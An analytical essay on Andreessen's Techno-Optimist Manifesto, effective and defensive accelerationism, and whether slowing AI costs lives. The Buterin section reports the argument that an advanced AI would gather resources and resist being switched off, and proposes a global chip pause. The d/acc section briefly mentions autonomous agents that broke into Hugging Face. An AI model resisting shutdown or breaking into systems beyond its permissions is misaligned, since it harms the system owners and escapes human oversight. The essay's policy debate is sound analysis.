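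Andreessen also uses David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to claim that a free market guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology". In this theory, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because typing takes up time she could bill to clients. This reasoning depends on the lawyer having limited hours. If an AI system can do both jobs and a company can cheaply start another copy, the company gives up very little by letting the AI type. The secretary may still find work while computing power is scarce, but Ricardo's theory does not guarantee her a wage she can live on.

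Andreessen then describes a feedback loop between intelligence and energy, in which smarter machines would help engineers find cheaper energy, and cheaper energy would run more machines. He wants to "drive them both to infinity", but he doesn't estimate how strong the loop is, which determines whether the gains level off. Suppose a first round of improvements makes the economy $100 billion richer. If each later round adds 90% as much as the one before, the total gain levels off at $1 trillion, but if each adds 110% as much, the total grows without limit.

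He supports the stronger version with Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances speed up later advances. Despite its name, it is an extrapolation from past trends. It fits computer chips well but not the American economy, where productivity growth has slowed since the 1960s.

The manifesto proposes raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiplying it by 1,000. In *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?*, the physicist Mark Buchanan points out a limit that Andreessen missed. Using that much energy would warm the planet about 30 times faster than it is warming now, however clean the source.

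Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The average American uses about 9 kilowatts. If eight billion people each used 1,000 times as much, they would release about 140 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which absorbs only about 240 watts per square metre from the sun. Andreessen also wants people to settle other planets, where they could use some of this energy, and he may not have meant the 1,000-fold figure very seriously. Still, energy growth on this scale would harm the environment, and he had promised that it need not.

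Andreessen concludes by endorsing accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do, and he considers it a form of murder when people die because AI that would have saved them was delayed. Accelerationism would not follow even if every earlier step in the argument were sound. Growth may depend on technology without requiring every technology to be developed as fast as possible. A government could speed up vaccine development and restrict the tools for making viruses, and the economy would still grow.

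### What Nordhaus measured

The most important of the manifesto's few figures is the share of a technology's economic value that its creators capture. Andreessen writes that the economist William Nordhaus "has shown" this share to be only about 2%. The other 98% goes to society, he argues, so innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus published the estimate in a 2004 working paper. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), he put the innovators' share at 2.2% for American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Andreessen reported the share fairly, though 2.2% makes the ratio about 44 to 1.

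Nordhaus was estimating what he called Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. These are profits above the normal return for investing money and taking risks. He estimated that innovators capture 7% of an innovation's benefit in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the product.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society forever. The inventor makes an extra profit of $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. At a discount rate of 9%, the benefit to society is worth about $1,210 today. The inventor's extra profit is worth about $26, or 2.2% of the benefit to society.

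None of the other 97.8% is generosity. By this calculation, a company could earn the normal return on its capital every year and still count as having captured none of the value it created. Innovation is much better described as self-interested than as "philanthropic", and Andreessen himself quotes Adam Smith, earlier in the same part of the manifesto, on how we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence.

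The estimate is also an average, and NBER notes that the share varies greatly between industries. Weather forecasters keep almost nothing, because their knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large share. Nordhaus thought the share was probably lower in computing and software than elsewhere, because imitators followed quickly. But his data end in 2001, before Google and Facebook had shown how long an internet company could keep its users. AI developers may also keep a small share, because they have quickly matched each other's models, but nobody can infer that from a twentieth-century figure for the whole economy.

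Nordhaus calculated the benefits of innovation from productivity, which leaves out harm that never appears in a company's accounts. By this measure, a factory that doubles its output by poisoning a river is innovative. If companies receive only a small part of the good their products do, they may also pay for only a small part of the damage. An AI company that caused a disaster could lose everything it owned and still not cover most of the damage. The gap between private and social returns is a reason to regulate some products as well as to welcome others.

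The figure is also a reason to subsidise research. Praise for it as good value goes back to Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), in which the economist Don Boudreaux calculated that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. He noted that innovators may work so cheaply partly because they are too optimistic about their chances. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) quoted him and raised the concern that people invest too little in new ideas, though the hope of fame partly offsets this. Governments usually respond to such underinvestment with grants, prizes and public laboratories.

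Nordhaus also argued that investors had overvalued "New Economy" companies in computing, software and telecommunications. The value of these companies had risen by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, in a boom that Netscape's stock market debut had helped to start. That increase would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created, but by his estimates it should have been about $400 billion. A venture capitalist who believes the 2% figure has good reason to be careful about what he pays for AI companies.

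### The manifesto and the 2020 essay

The manifesto ends with "It's time to build", the title of the 2020 essay, but gives a different explanation of what went wrong.

| | 2020 essay | 2023 manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Lack of desire and will, inertia, regulatory capture | A "demoralization campaign" against technology lasting six decades |
| Role of the state | Should support new industries, press universities to grow, and prove it can build | Markets should direct the economy and pay for research, welfare and defence |
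| Treatment of the left | A challenge to "prove the superior model" | Some techno-optimists are left-wing, but socialism is an enemy |
| Opponents | Incumbents and complacency; critics may propose other things to build | Bad ideas, and the experts and institutions that hold them |
| Place of AI | None | A "universal problem solver" that will save lives |
| Remedy | More homes, schools, factories and reactors | Faster technology, freer markets, and no precautionary principle |

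In "It's Time to Build" (2020), Andreessen told Americans that "the problem is will", criticizing his readers and himself. In the 2023 manifesto he wrote "We have the will", sided with his readers, and blamed an enemy instead.

The manifesto repeats parts of "It's Time to Build." In both, Andreessen attacks regulatory capture and treats falling prices as the mark of success. He also borrows the economist Nicholas Stern's line about taking care of people we don't know, applying it to capitalism in 2020 and to markets in 2023. The manifesto's list of enemies adds "vetocracy," a word Ezra Klein had used against him in 2020. Andreessen only names the idea, without proposing the new decision-making procedures that a vetocracy needs.

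Andreessen also calls for nuclear power in both texts. In 2020 he included reactors in his challenge to the public sector. In 2023 he blamed their absence on the precautionary principle, which he said was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. In the usual account, however, West German officials developed the principle in the early 1970s as part of environmental policy, and air pollution was one of their main concerns. Opponents of nuclear power did invoke precaution later, but American utilities also cancelled reactors because costs had soared and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected.

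The economist John Quiggin (2023) thought nuclear power was the wrong example for Andreessen to choose. He argued that it made sense in the late 1990s, when wind and solar were still too expensive, but that new plants have since barely kept pace with closures. Solar capacity was now growing by around 400 gigawatts a year, almost as much as the total capacity of the world's reactors. That comparison overstates solar's contribution, because panels produce nothing at night and a year's additions generate only about a fifth as much electricity as the reactors do. Even so, five years of additions at that rate would match the output of an industry that had been building for more than sixty years. The growth of solar power supports Andreessen's optimism about technology, but government subsidies also contributed a lot to it.

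The largest addition is a list of enemies, which includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle. Andreessen says his enemies are ideas and "not bad people", but he later describes the people who hold these ideas as sick with resentment.

Some of the items are odd choices for Andreessen. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for the teams that remove fraud and child abuse images from websites, and Meta, on whose board he sits, employs such teams. "Risk management" is also on the list, though every investment firm has to manage risk and tell its clients about it. a16z's standard legal notice, which warns that investors could lose all their money, appears below the manifesto on the same web page.

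In June, Andreessen had tried to refute the idea that AI might cause human extinction. The manifesto only lists "existential risk" alongside corporate social responsibility and attributes the whole list to bad ideas from the past, many of them "derived from Communism". This gives opponents of an AI law a convenient label for its supporters, but no argument about whether the danger is real.

### Nick Land and Marinetti

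In place of footnotes, the manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work Andreessen recommends, beginning with two anonymous accounts that promoted effective accelerationism, an online movement for advancing AI and markets as fast as possible. Critics took most interest in two other names, Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti.

Land is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Andreessen credits him with the term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. In his writing of that decade, Land welcomed the merging of technology and capitalism into a runaway process that escapes human control and leaves nothing recognisably human behind. Andreessen adopts the idea of the machine but expects it to benefit people, writing that it "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that "all the machines work for us".

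Andreessen gives no reason for preferring his prediction to Land's, although they disagree about the main question in AI safety, whether people will stay in control of machines more capable than they are. Land's pessimism may be wrong, but it makes him a strange authority to cite for the claim that people can safely speed the process up.

Land later became a leading writer of the neoreactionary movement, which rejects democracy. The manifesto, by contrast, says that strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace" and treats authoritarianism as an enemy. The borrowing shows that Andreessen had read Land, or people influenced by him, and found the image useful.

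Andreessen borrowed more directly from Marinetti, an Italian poet who founded the Futurist movement in 1909 with a manifesto in praise of speed, machines and violence. Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen changed "poetry" to "technology" and credited "a manifesto of a different time and place", naming Marinetti only later, in the list of saints. The 1909 manifesto also glorified war and called for the destruction of museums and libraries. A decade later Marinetti helped write the Fascist Manifesto, an early programme of Mussolini's movement.

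Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023), an article in a left-wing American magazine, goes too far in accusing Andreessen of using a fascist's words to imagine a race of technologically augmented "supermen". Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen mostly recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork. He also writes that technology does not care about anyone's race, religion or sex. Italian Fascists wanted to subordinate the individual and the economy to the state, which is close to the opposite of what Andreessen wants.

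The passage shows a taste for conquest that was missing in 2020. Andreessen calls techno-optimists "conquerors" and human beings "the apex predator", whereas "It's Time to Build" counted looking after people as a way to contribute. He could have praised trains and skyscrapers without quoting Marinetti, and his choice to quote him reflects on his judgement.

The other saints make it even harder to infer a political programme from the list. Bertrand Russell was a socialist who, with Albert Einstein, warned in 1955 that nuclear war might end the human race. John von Neumann published the essay "Can We Survive Technology?" that same year. Both worried publicly about existential risk before it had that name. Nordhaus has spent much of his career arguing for a tax on carbon emissions, and John Galt is a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Nobody could agree with all of them. The laws Andreessen has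 opposed and the candidates he has funded are much better evidence of his politics than the list.

### Praise and criticism

Tobias Lütke, who co-founded the online shopping company Shopify, praised the manifesto, as did Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the investor Steven Sinofsky. All three had business ties to Andreessen. He and Lütke both sat on Coinbase's board, and Sinofsky was a board partner at a16z. Two weeks before the manifesto appeared, James Pethokoukis had published *The Conservative Futurist*, a book with a similar message. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please!, he was delighted at how well the two works went together.

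For his book *On the Edge* (2024), the statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84% of them. He thought some of the others were exaggerated, and he rejected accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival.

Silver's score is a fair measure of how reasonable much of the text is, but a poor measure of how far he agreed with its conclusion, because it gives "rich is better than poor" the same weight as the call to speed up AI. Someone can accept nearly all of the manifesto, including most of its claims about markets and growth, and still want the government to test frontier models.

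Many critics objected to the manifesto's form. Henry Farrell called it a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", after the early Christian statement of faith, and the historian Adam Tooze saw in it an American "faith-based view of history". In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees with him. A manifesto need not meet the standards of a journal article, but this one professes belief in the "actual Scientific Method" and in questioning experts. In June, Andreessen had compared people worried about AI to an apocalypse cult. Farrell thought the dispute over AI resembled a religious schism, with believers on both sides.

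In The New York Times, Elizabeth Spiers called the manifesto "rambling and often contradictory" and compared it unfavourably with the Unabomber's. The comparison is only an insult, but the charge of contradiction has some basis. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, then lists them among his enemies. Governments sometimes create them, which could be his reply, but a social network can also become dominant because everyone's friends already use it.

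He also denies being a utopian or having a political philosophy. The title of Meyer's (2023) Fortune article, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputes both claims. The manifesto names socialism as an enemy, which makes it political by any normal definition. On utopianism, Andreessen says he follows what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which accepts human limits. Sowell's best-known summary of it is that there are no solutions, only trade-offs. But Andreessen believes more technology can solve every material problem, and he hopes to make all physical goods as cheap as pencils.

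Andreessen supports his claim about material problems with examples such as electric lighting for darkness, heating for cold and vaccines for pandemics. These are all successes, so they cannot show how often technology fails. In an article on interest.co.nz, Nicholas Agar and Stuart Whatley attribute such confidence to "horizon bias", the tendency to assume that anything experts can imagine doing with technology is nearly within reach. Andreessen's promise that nuclear fusion is coming may be an example.

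Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of the internet, wanted to judge the tech industry by its record. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* he argued that Andreessen uses optimism as a "shield" against that test. An earlier generation of techno-optimists had made promises about the internet thirty years before. They said, for example, that technology would solve environmental problems, but Karpf thought the trends were still bad despite recent progress in clean energy. His test is reasonable, but the results are more mixed than he allowed, because the internet has also given billions of people free access to information, maps and video calls.

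The economist Joshua Gans objected that a society made up entirely of techno-optimists would make less progress. Markets work partly because people disagree about what a technology is worth, and somebody has to confront its faults before anyone will fix them. On this view, Andreessen's "discovery machine" depends partly on the people he calls enemies. Buchanan, who considers himself a techno-optimist, similarly wrote in Nature Physics in February 2024 that researchers have to deal with a technology's consequences, and gave work on safer plastics as an example.

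Criticism also came from the right. An article in The American Mind, a conservative magazine, objected that Andreessen had turned a useful tool into the highest good, and recommended "Techno-Skeptics" who value technology without expecting it to solve all of life's problems. Andreessen had partly anticipated this objection by writing that material abundance leaves room for religion, politics and different ways of living. But he also wrote that technology liberates the human soul, which treats it as more than a tool.

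Andreessen's firm, a16z, has continued to promote the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted an October 2023 podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about the manifesto, and included a link to the full text. In May 2026 Andreessen restated one of the manifesto's main claims in remarks to Joe Rogan about AI augmenting workers.

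## Effective accelerationism and defensive accelerationism

The list of patron saints in Andreessen's manifesto begins with BasedBeffJezos and bayeslord, the Twitter names of two founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). Members of the movement oppose AI safety regulation. Six weeks after the manifesto appeared, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded with defensive accelerationism (d/acc). He wanted to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and he was wary of the rest.

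### A joke that caught on

Jezos announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the response as a mixture of approval, criticism and bafflement. The following March, the founders described the movement's origins in a live audio conversation with Andreessen, available as a rough transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The founders had got to know each other in similar conversations at three or four in the morning, with 20 people or fewer. They shared a dislike of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The name "effective accelerationism" began as a joke at the expense of effective altruists, many of whom consider extinction from AI one of the world's most urgent problems.

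Jezos said he wanted to give hope to talented friends who had become depressed by reading forecasts of doom. Bayeslord was reacting to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom asked what would keep civilisation safe if almost anyone could cause mass destruction. Bostrom considered constant surveillance and a powerful world government as possible requirements for safety. He did not recommend them, but bayeslord feared that rich effective altruists would try to bring them about.

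The founders of e/acc were too busy to write long rebuttals, so they published a few principles instead. Bayeslord said this turned out to help, because it gave critics less to attack. Having so few stated principles also makes e/acc hard to assess, since its followers can disown almost any particular claim.

### The thermodynamic argument

The fullest early statement of effective accelerationism (e/acc) is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published on 10 July. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", which tries to explain how life could arise from ordinary matter. A plant or an animal takes in free energy (energy that can do work), uses it to maintain and copy itself, and gives off heat. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more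 free energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder.

They then apply this principle on larger and larger scales. Living things that copy themselves use more energy, so evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence helps an organism find new resources within its own lifetime, without waiting for evolution. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and capitalism directs resources to those that are most useful to civilisation. They conclude that a market is a form of intelligence and that heavy regulation interferes with the process that produced life.

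The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares the probability that a small system goes through some change with the probability that it goes through the exact reverse. In the simplest case, where the system's own entropy stays the same:

probability of the change ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. But the theorem compares a change with its reverse, whereas Jezos and bayeslord were comparing different futures. Which of two futures is more likely also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. A log, for example, would release a lot of heat if it burned, but it can sit in a shed for decades without catching fire.

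People also matter very little by this standard. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly all of which becomes heat with or without people, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts. A solar panel mostly makes sunlight do some work before it becomes the same heat. A physical tendency towards higher entropy would therefore hardly favour a solar-powered civilisation over a bare desert.

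### Variety and its limits

The case for markets in the *Notes* is independent of the thermodynamics. It uses the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of an industry is firms growing by 5% a year and half is firms growing by 15%, so average growth is 10%. After a year the faster firms make up slightly more of the industry, and average growth rises to 10.2%. If half the firms instead shrink by 10% a year and half grow by 30%, average growth also starts at 10% but rises to 13.6% after a year.

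This is a good reason to let many companies try different things. Jezos's example was Covid-19. He thought American states had found better policies by experimenting, while China imposed one policy on everybody. Taiwan doesn't fit his argument well, because it also had a national policy and had a far lower death rate than the United States in the first year and a half of the pandemic.

The argument also assumes that a failure mainly hurts the firm that fails. Selection cannot correct a mistake that kills everyone, which is what some people fear from AI. Jezos admitted that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but thought the greater potential for upside made up for it. This is often true of ordinary products, because other firms survive to copy whatever worked.

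Jezos and bayeslord also argue that society is too complex for anyone to predict, so regulators cannot control it. This argument, like Hayek's in the manifesto, is much stronger against planning an entire economy than against a law requiring tests of an AI model.

### From what happens to what should happen

Up to this point, the *Notes* describe what matter and markets supposedly tend to do. Jezos and bayeslord then write that e/acc aims not only to acknowledge this process "but also help its acceleration", which they call following the "will of the universe". Nothing in the physics supports this move from describing a process to adopting it as a goal. Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, people would still have to decide whether that was good.

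A reader commenting under the post made the point with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer. He says the universe wants her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. He may be right about the chemistry, but that gives her no reason to go without treatment.

The founders of e/acc plainly thought that governments could slow AI down. When the 2023 conversation turned to regulating AI chips and licensing the training of models, bayeslord called this "a massive risk for the acceleration". Some defenders of e/acc nevertheless reply that resistance is pointless because anyone who fights the universe will lose. If that were true, the process would not need a movement to help it along.

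A better reply adds to the physics the claims that conscious and intelligent life is good, that more of it is better, and that competition is the best way to get it. This argument is at least valid, and parts of the *Notes* can be read as making it. But more intelligent life need not include any humans. The *Notes* say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into machines to reach the stars. Someone who wants their grandchildren to inherit the Earth can reject that goal without getting any physics wrong.

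The *Notes* try to reassure such readers by saying that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and chess programs already beat every human player without any sign of being conscious. The *Notes* also point out that humans would not exist if earlier species had been afraid of producing successors, but most of those species are extinct.

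### What Andreessen took from e/acc

E/acc began two years after "It's Time to Build", but there is little sign that it grew out of the essay. The *Notes* mention England, Fisher, Nick Land and Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at a16z, but not Andreessen or his essay. Nobody brought up the essay in the March 2023 conversation either, although Andreessen was there and the founders talked a lot about building. Jezos complained that people who want to slow technology down "aren't builders". This resembles Andreessen's language, but praise for builders was common in Silicon Valley, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the essay influenced him.

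There is much better evidence that Andreessen adopted e/acc. He told the founders he was "not sure" he was a full effective accelerationist, and asked them to judge. He then said stagnation had been the main problem of the past 50 years, and society needed more technology and growth. Jezos replied, "Nailed it." By that summer Andreessen had added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile, and in October he named the two founders in his manifesto. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* connects his embrace of the movement with the manifesto's "techno-capital machine", a phrase Jezos had used repeatedly in front of him in March.

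Andreessen was already an optimist about technology before e/acc, and his summary left out the thermodynamics. He also brought two of the manifesto's other themes to the conversation himself: the attack on the precautionary principle and the comparison of his opponents to communists. The movement gave him a name for his views, some vocabulary and enthusiastic allies. Seven months before he published the manifesto, he warned the founders to beware of "scribblers" who put together a large and cohesive philosophy, and gave Lenin as an example.

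### Jezos gets a name

In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compared voice recordings, and the results supported the identification. Studio Dirt put his following at about 67,000 at the time and noted that e/acc called itself leaderless, although he was its best-known figure. Verdon continued to use both names. In February 2024 he defended the movement in Adams and Hoffman's podcast episode *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024).

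Forbes's decision to name him was controversial, but it showed readers that he had a commercial interest in the debate. Verdon had founded Extropic, a start-up that designs computer hardware for AI. As Jezos, he had warned against government control of AI chips and said he wanted to develop hardware that did not depend on the existing supply chain. Readers could not take his commercial interest into account while he was anonymous, though it does not make his argument wrong, any more than Andreessen's does.

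The movement's ideas had also entered ordinary politics by then. That month Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned a defence conference that moving fast and breaking things was too dangerous for AI. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism when he welcomed the result. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accused the movement of presenting technology as inevitable and then subordinating human dignity to it. The charge fits the "will of the universe" passage well, but it fits Andreessen less well because he promised that the machines would work for people.

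### Buterin's "My techno-optimism"

On 27 November 2023, Buterin published "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with much of what Andreessen said about the past. On a chart of life expectancy over the last century, both world wars appear as dips in a rising line. He thought that delaying technology by even a decade could do enormous harm, and he sympathised with e/acc's complaint that American drug regulators are too cautious.

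Buterin disagreed about what makes technology turn out well. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate and government-funded research. In his view, these successes came from deliberate effort, and no "techno-capital machine" would have produced them automatically. People therefore need to choose which technologies to speed up, because pursuing profit will not always lead to the right ones.

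In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) added that people are quite good at giving up harmful technologies, even profitable ones such as asbestos. He also noted that Buterin never said how markets should change. The examples of smog and ozone loss have another weakness as a guide to AI, because both problems built up slowly and left people time to respond.

Buterin thought AI might leave less time. He treated it as a special case because earlier inventions left humans as the most intelligent species, whereas AI is "a new type of mind" that might overtake them. Whatever its goal, such a mind would probably benefit from gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, and people could get in the way of both. He called the argument speculative but thought it had survived enough criticism to deserve some worry.

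Buterin was also uneasy about a future in which AI is friendly. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live comfortably under the care of superintelligent machines called Minds, and Buterin thought these people were little more than pets. He expected competition to push the real world in the same direction, since a society that let machines decide would outperform one that insisted on human control. Nielsen replied that people still run chess, even though computers are vastly better at it. But people play chess because they enjoy it, while an army or a company that ignores better advice can lose to a rival that takes it.

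OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin also feared that similar technology might let a handful of rulers control a whole country. Robots would obey orders to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse. He therefore distrusted plans to make AI safe by handing it to one trusted company or government. For the same reason, he distrusted e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which seemed to assume that the strongest country would always be on the right side. When he polled his followers on three platforms, they overwhelmingly preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to seeing it monopolised.

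| | E/acc's founders | Andreessen in 2023 | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why speed technology up? | The universe favours civilisations that capture more energy | Growth is the source of everything good | Technology has greatly improved life, and delay is costly |
| What should steer it? | Competition | Markets | Markets, plus deliberate support for defensive technology |
| What happens to people? | Intelligence may leave biology behind | Machines work for people | People keep control, and may eventually merge with machines |
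| Is extinction from AI a serious risk? | No, and central control is a greater danger | No | Yes, though the argument for it is speculative |

### Why defence

The "d" in d/acc can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and Buterin thought the four went together. His favourite example was Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, so its people could stay free and open to trade without a strong ruler to protect them. On the Mongolian steppe, where attack was easy, people had to conquer or be conquered. He hoped better technology could make the rest of the world more like Switzerland.

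He divided defence into protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. His example of the last is Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now X) that adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree with each other find the correction helpful.

A hypothetical epidemic illustrates how defence can work without a central authority. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Filters in public buildings halve that to 1.5, and cheap home tests reduce it by another 40%, to 0.9, because people who test positive stay in. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would then produce about 35 new cases, compared with nearly 6 million without the filters and tests, if there were enough people left to infect. The government would not have to impose a lockdown or keep a list of infected people.

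Bayeslord had made a related argument in March 2023, that restricting powerful models to a few companies was dangerous because everyone else would be unprepared when an attacker eventually got one. If the models spread early, hospitals and banks could adapt as the models improved. This is the founders' best safety argument, but it works only if defenders can adapt as fast as attackers. Buterin did not assume they could, so he wanted to work on the defences directly. He later wrote that wherever attack is easier than defence, spreading power leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who takes over by promising protection.

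Some technologies, such as air filters and vaccines, are easier to classify as defensive than others. A program that finds software flaws helps both the owner who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them, and which of them benefits more may depend on how quickly people install updates. Buterin recommended AI tools that respond closely to their users over systems that act alone, and later brain implants that would let people keep up with AI. Developers have since instead built agents that work for hours without supervision, such as those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

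### A pause button

The essay pleased both sides of the AI debate. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, told Buterin in an interview that this was a very rare achievement. But some AI safety researchers thought he had left out the hard part. They argued that if AI might become superintelligent within about six years, there would not be time to build all these defences, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work.

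Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling objection he had heard, but he was still cautious about regulation. He thought laws aimed at models above a certain training cost would become outdated quickly, and pointed to DeepSeek's V3, a leading model whose final training run cost about $6 million, not counting earlier research. He also expected governments to exempt their militaries, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster.

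His preferred rule was legal liability, mainly for people who use AI, but also for companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He also suggested making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI used it to cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have owed damages if the agents had gone on to cause a catastrophe from its computers. It would give companies a strong reason to improve their security, but it would also punish the victim of a break-in, perhaps one that no reasonable precaution could have stopped.

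If liability proved too weak, Buterin wanted a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would contain a component that shut it down unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would work for all the chips, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. The requirement would not apply to laptops and phones.

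If developers' computing power normally grows fourfold each year, a 90% cut sets them back about 20 months and a 99% cut about 40. Buterin accepted that the setback would be temporary, because a laptop can eventually do what once took a supercomputer. He wanted to use the extra time to build defences.

Buterin's proposal requires all three bodies to sign, so any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing, which is vetocracy on a global scale. That makes the pause easy to start in an emergency, but it would also let one body threaten a shutdown to get something else it wanted. Great powers would be unlikely to let foreigners shut down the AI their armies use. Still, the plan shows that someone can be enthusiastic about technology and also want a way to stop it.

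### Paying for protection

Buterin also returned to Nielsen's question about markets. Clean air in a station protects everybody who passes through, including people who pay nothing, so companies have little reason to provide it. One of his answers is quadratic funding, in which a common fund tops up private donations according to how many people give. The formula adds the square roots of the donations and squares the result. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000 in total, whereas a single gift of $100 earns no top-up. In practice, the organisers scale down the top-ups to fit the money available.

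Buterin acknowledged that the method often becomes a popularity contest, which favours visible projects over the obscure software that other programs depend on. He has since worked on a version in which jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others. Even so, he had done more than Andreessen did in 2020 to explain who would pay for public goods.

On 15 May 2026, Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, by Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026). In this conversation, Buterin discusses what he now calls "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them cooperate without taking away their freedom. He also discusses the danger of relying on AI too much.

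## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

Vitalik Buterin wanted a way to pause AI even though he thought delay was harmful. Andreessen had described the harm far more harshly in the manifesto, writing, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calling the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported the claim the next day. It noted that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would have him as a guest at his forum on AI a week later.

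The claim deserves a serious answer because delay has victims, and people debating AI safety rarely count them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI leads to a cancer cure a year later than it could have, nobody can name the patients who died during that year, and no official loses a job over them. Scott Alexander made the same point earlier about government in general. Anyone who wants to slow AI down should be able to say roughly how much harm the delay would do.

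### From slower AI to more deaths

Andreessen's claim holds only if AI would have prevented the deaths and a slowdown would have delayed the AI that could prevent them. Calling the deaths murder requires a further moral argument.

Andreessen wrote that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". Covid-19 shows why faster research does not always save lives quickly. Moderna's vaccine took two days to design, but trials and manufacturing took another eleven months, so a computer that designed it in a minute would barely have helped. Bostrom expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cure practically everything. But he thinks AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates only slowly, for the same reason.

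Even if a drug needs six years of testing, discovering it a year later still means that patients get it a year later. The delay does less harm when drugs already have to wait for trial patients and factory space, since discovering more drugs would mostly lengthen the queue.

Any loss of life would also depend on the rule. 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, replaced Andreessen's word "deceleration" with "regulation", but many regulations would hardly slow AI. A law that makes developers report accidents takes little time away from research. Even a pause wouldn't have to take away the AI that people already have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes one version in which companies stop improving their models and use all their computing power to serve customers. A hospital could keep using AI to read scans, though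 it would wait longer for a better system.

Rules that slow research directly may cause less delay than they seem to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a laboratory that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its computing power and reaches its goal in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is limited because computing power keeps growing, so the slower laboratory has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages.

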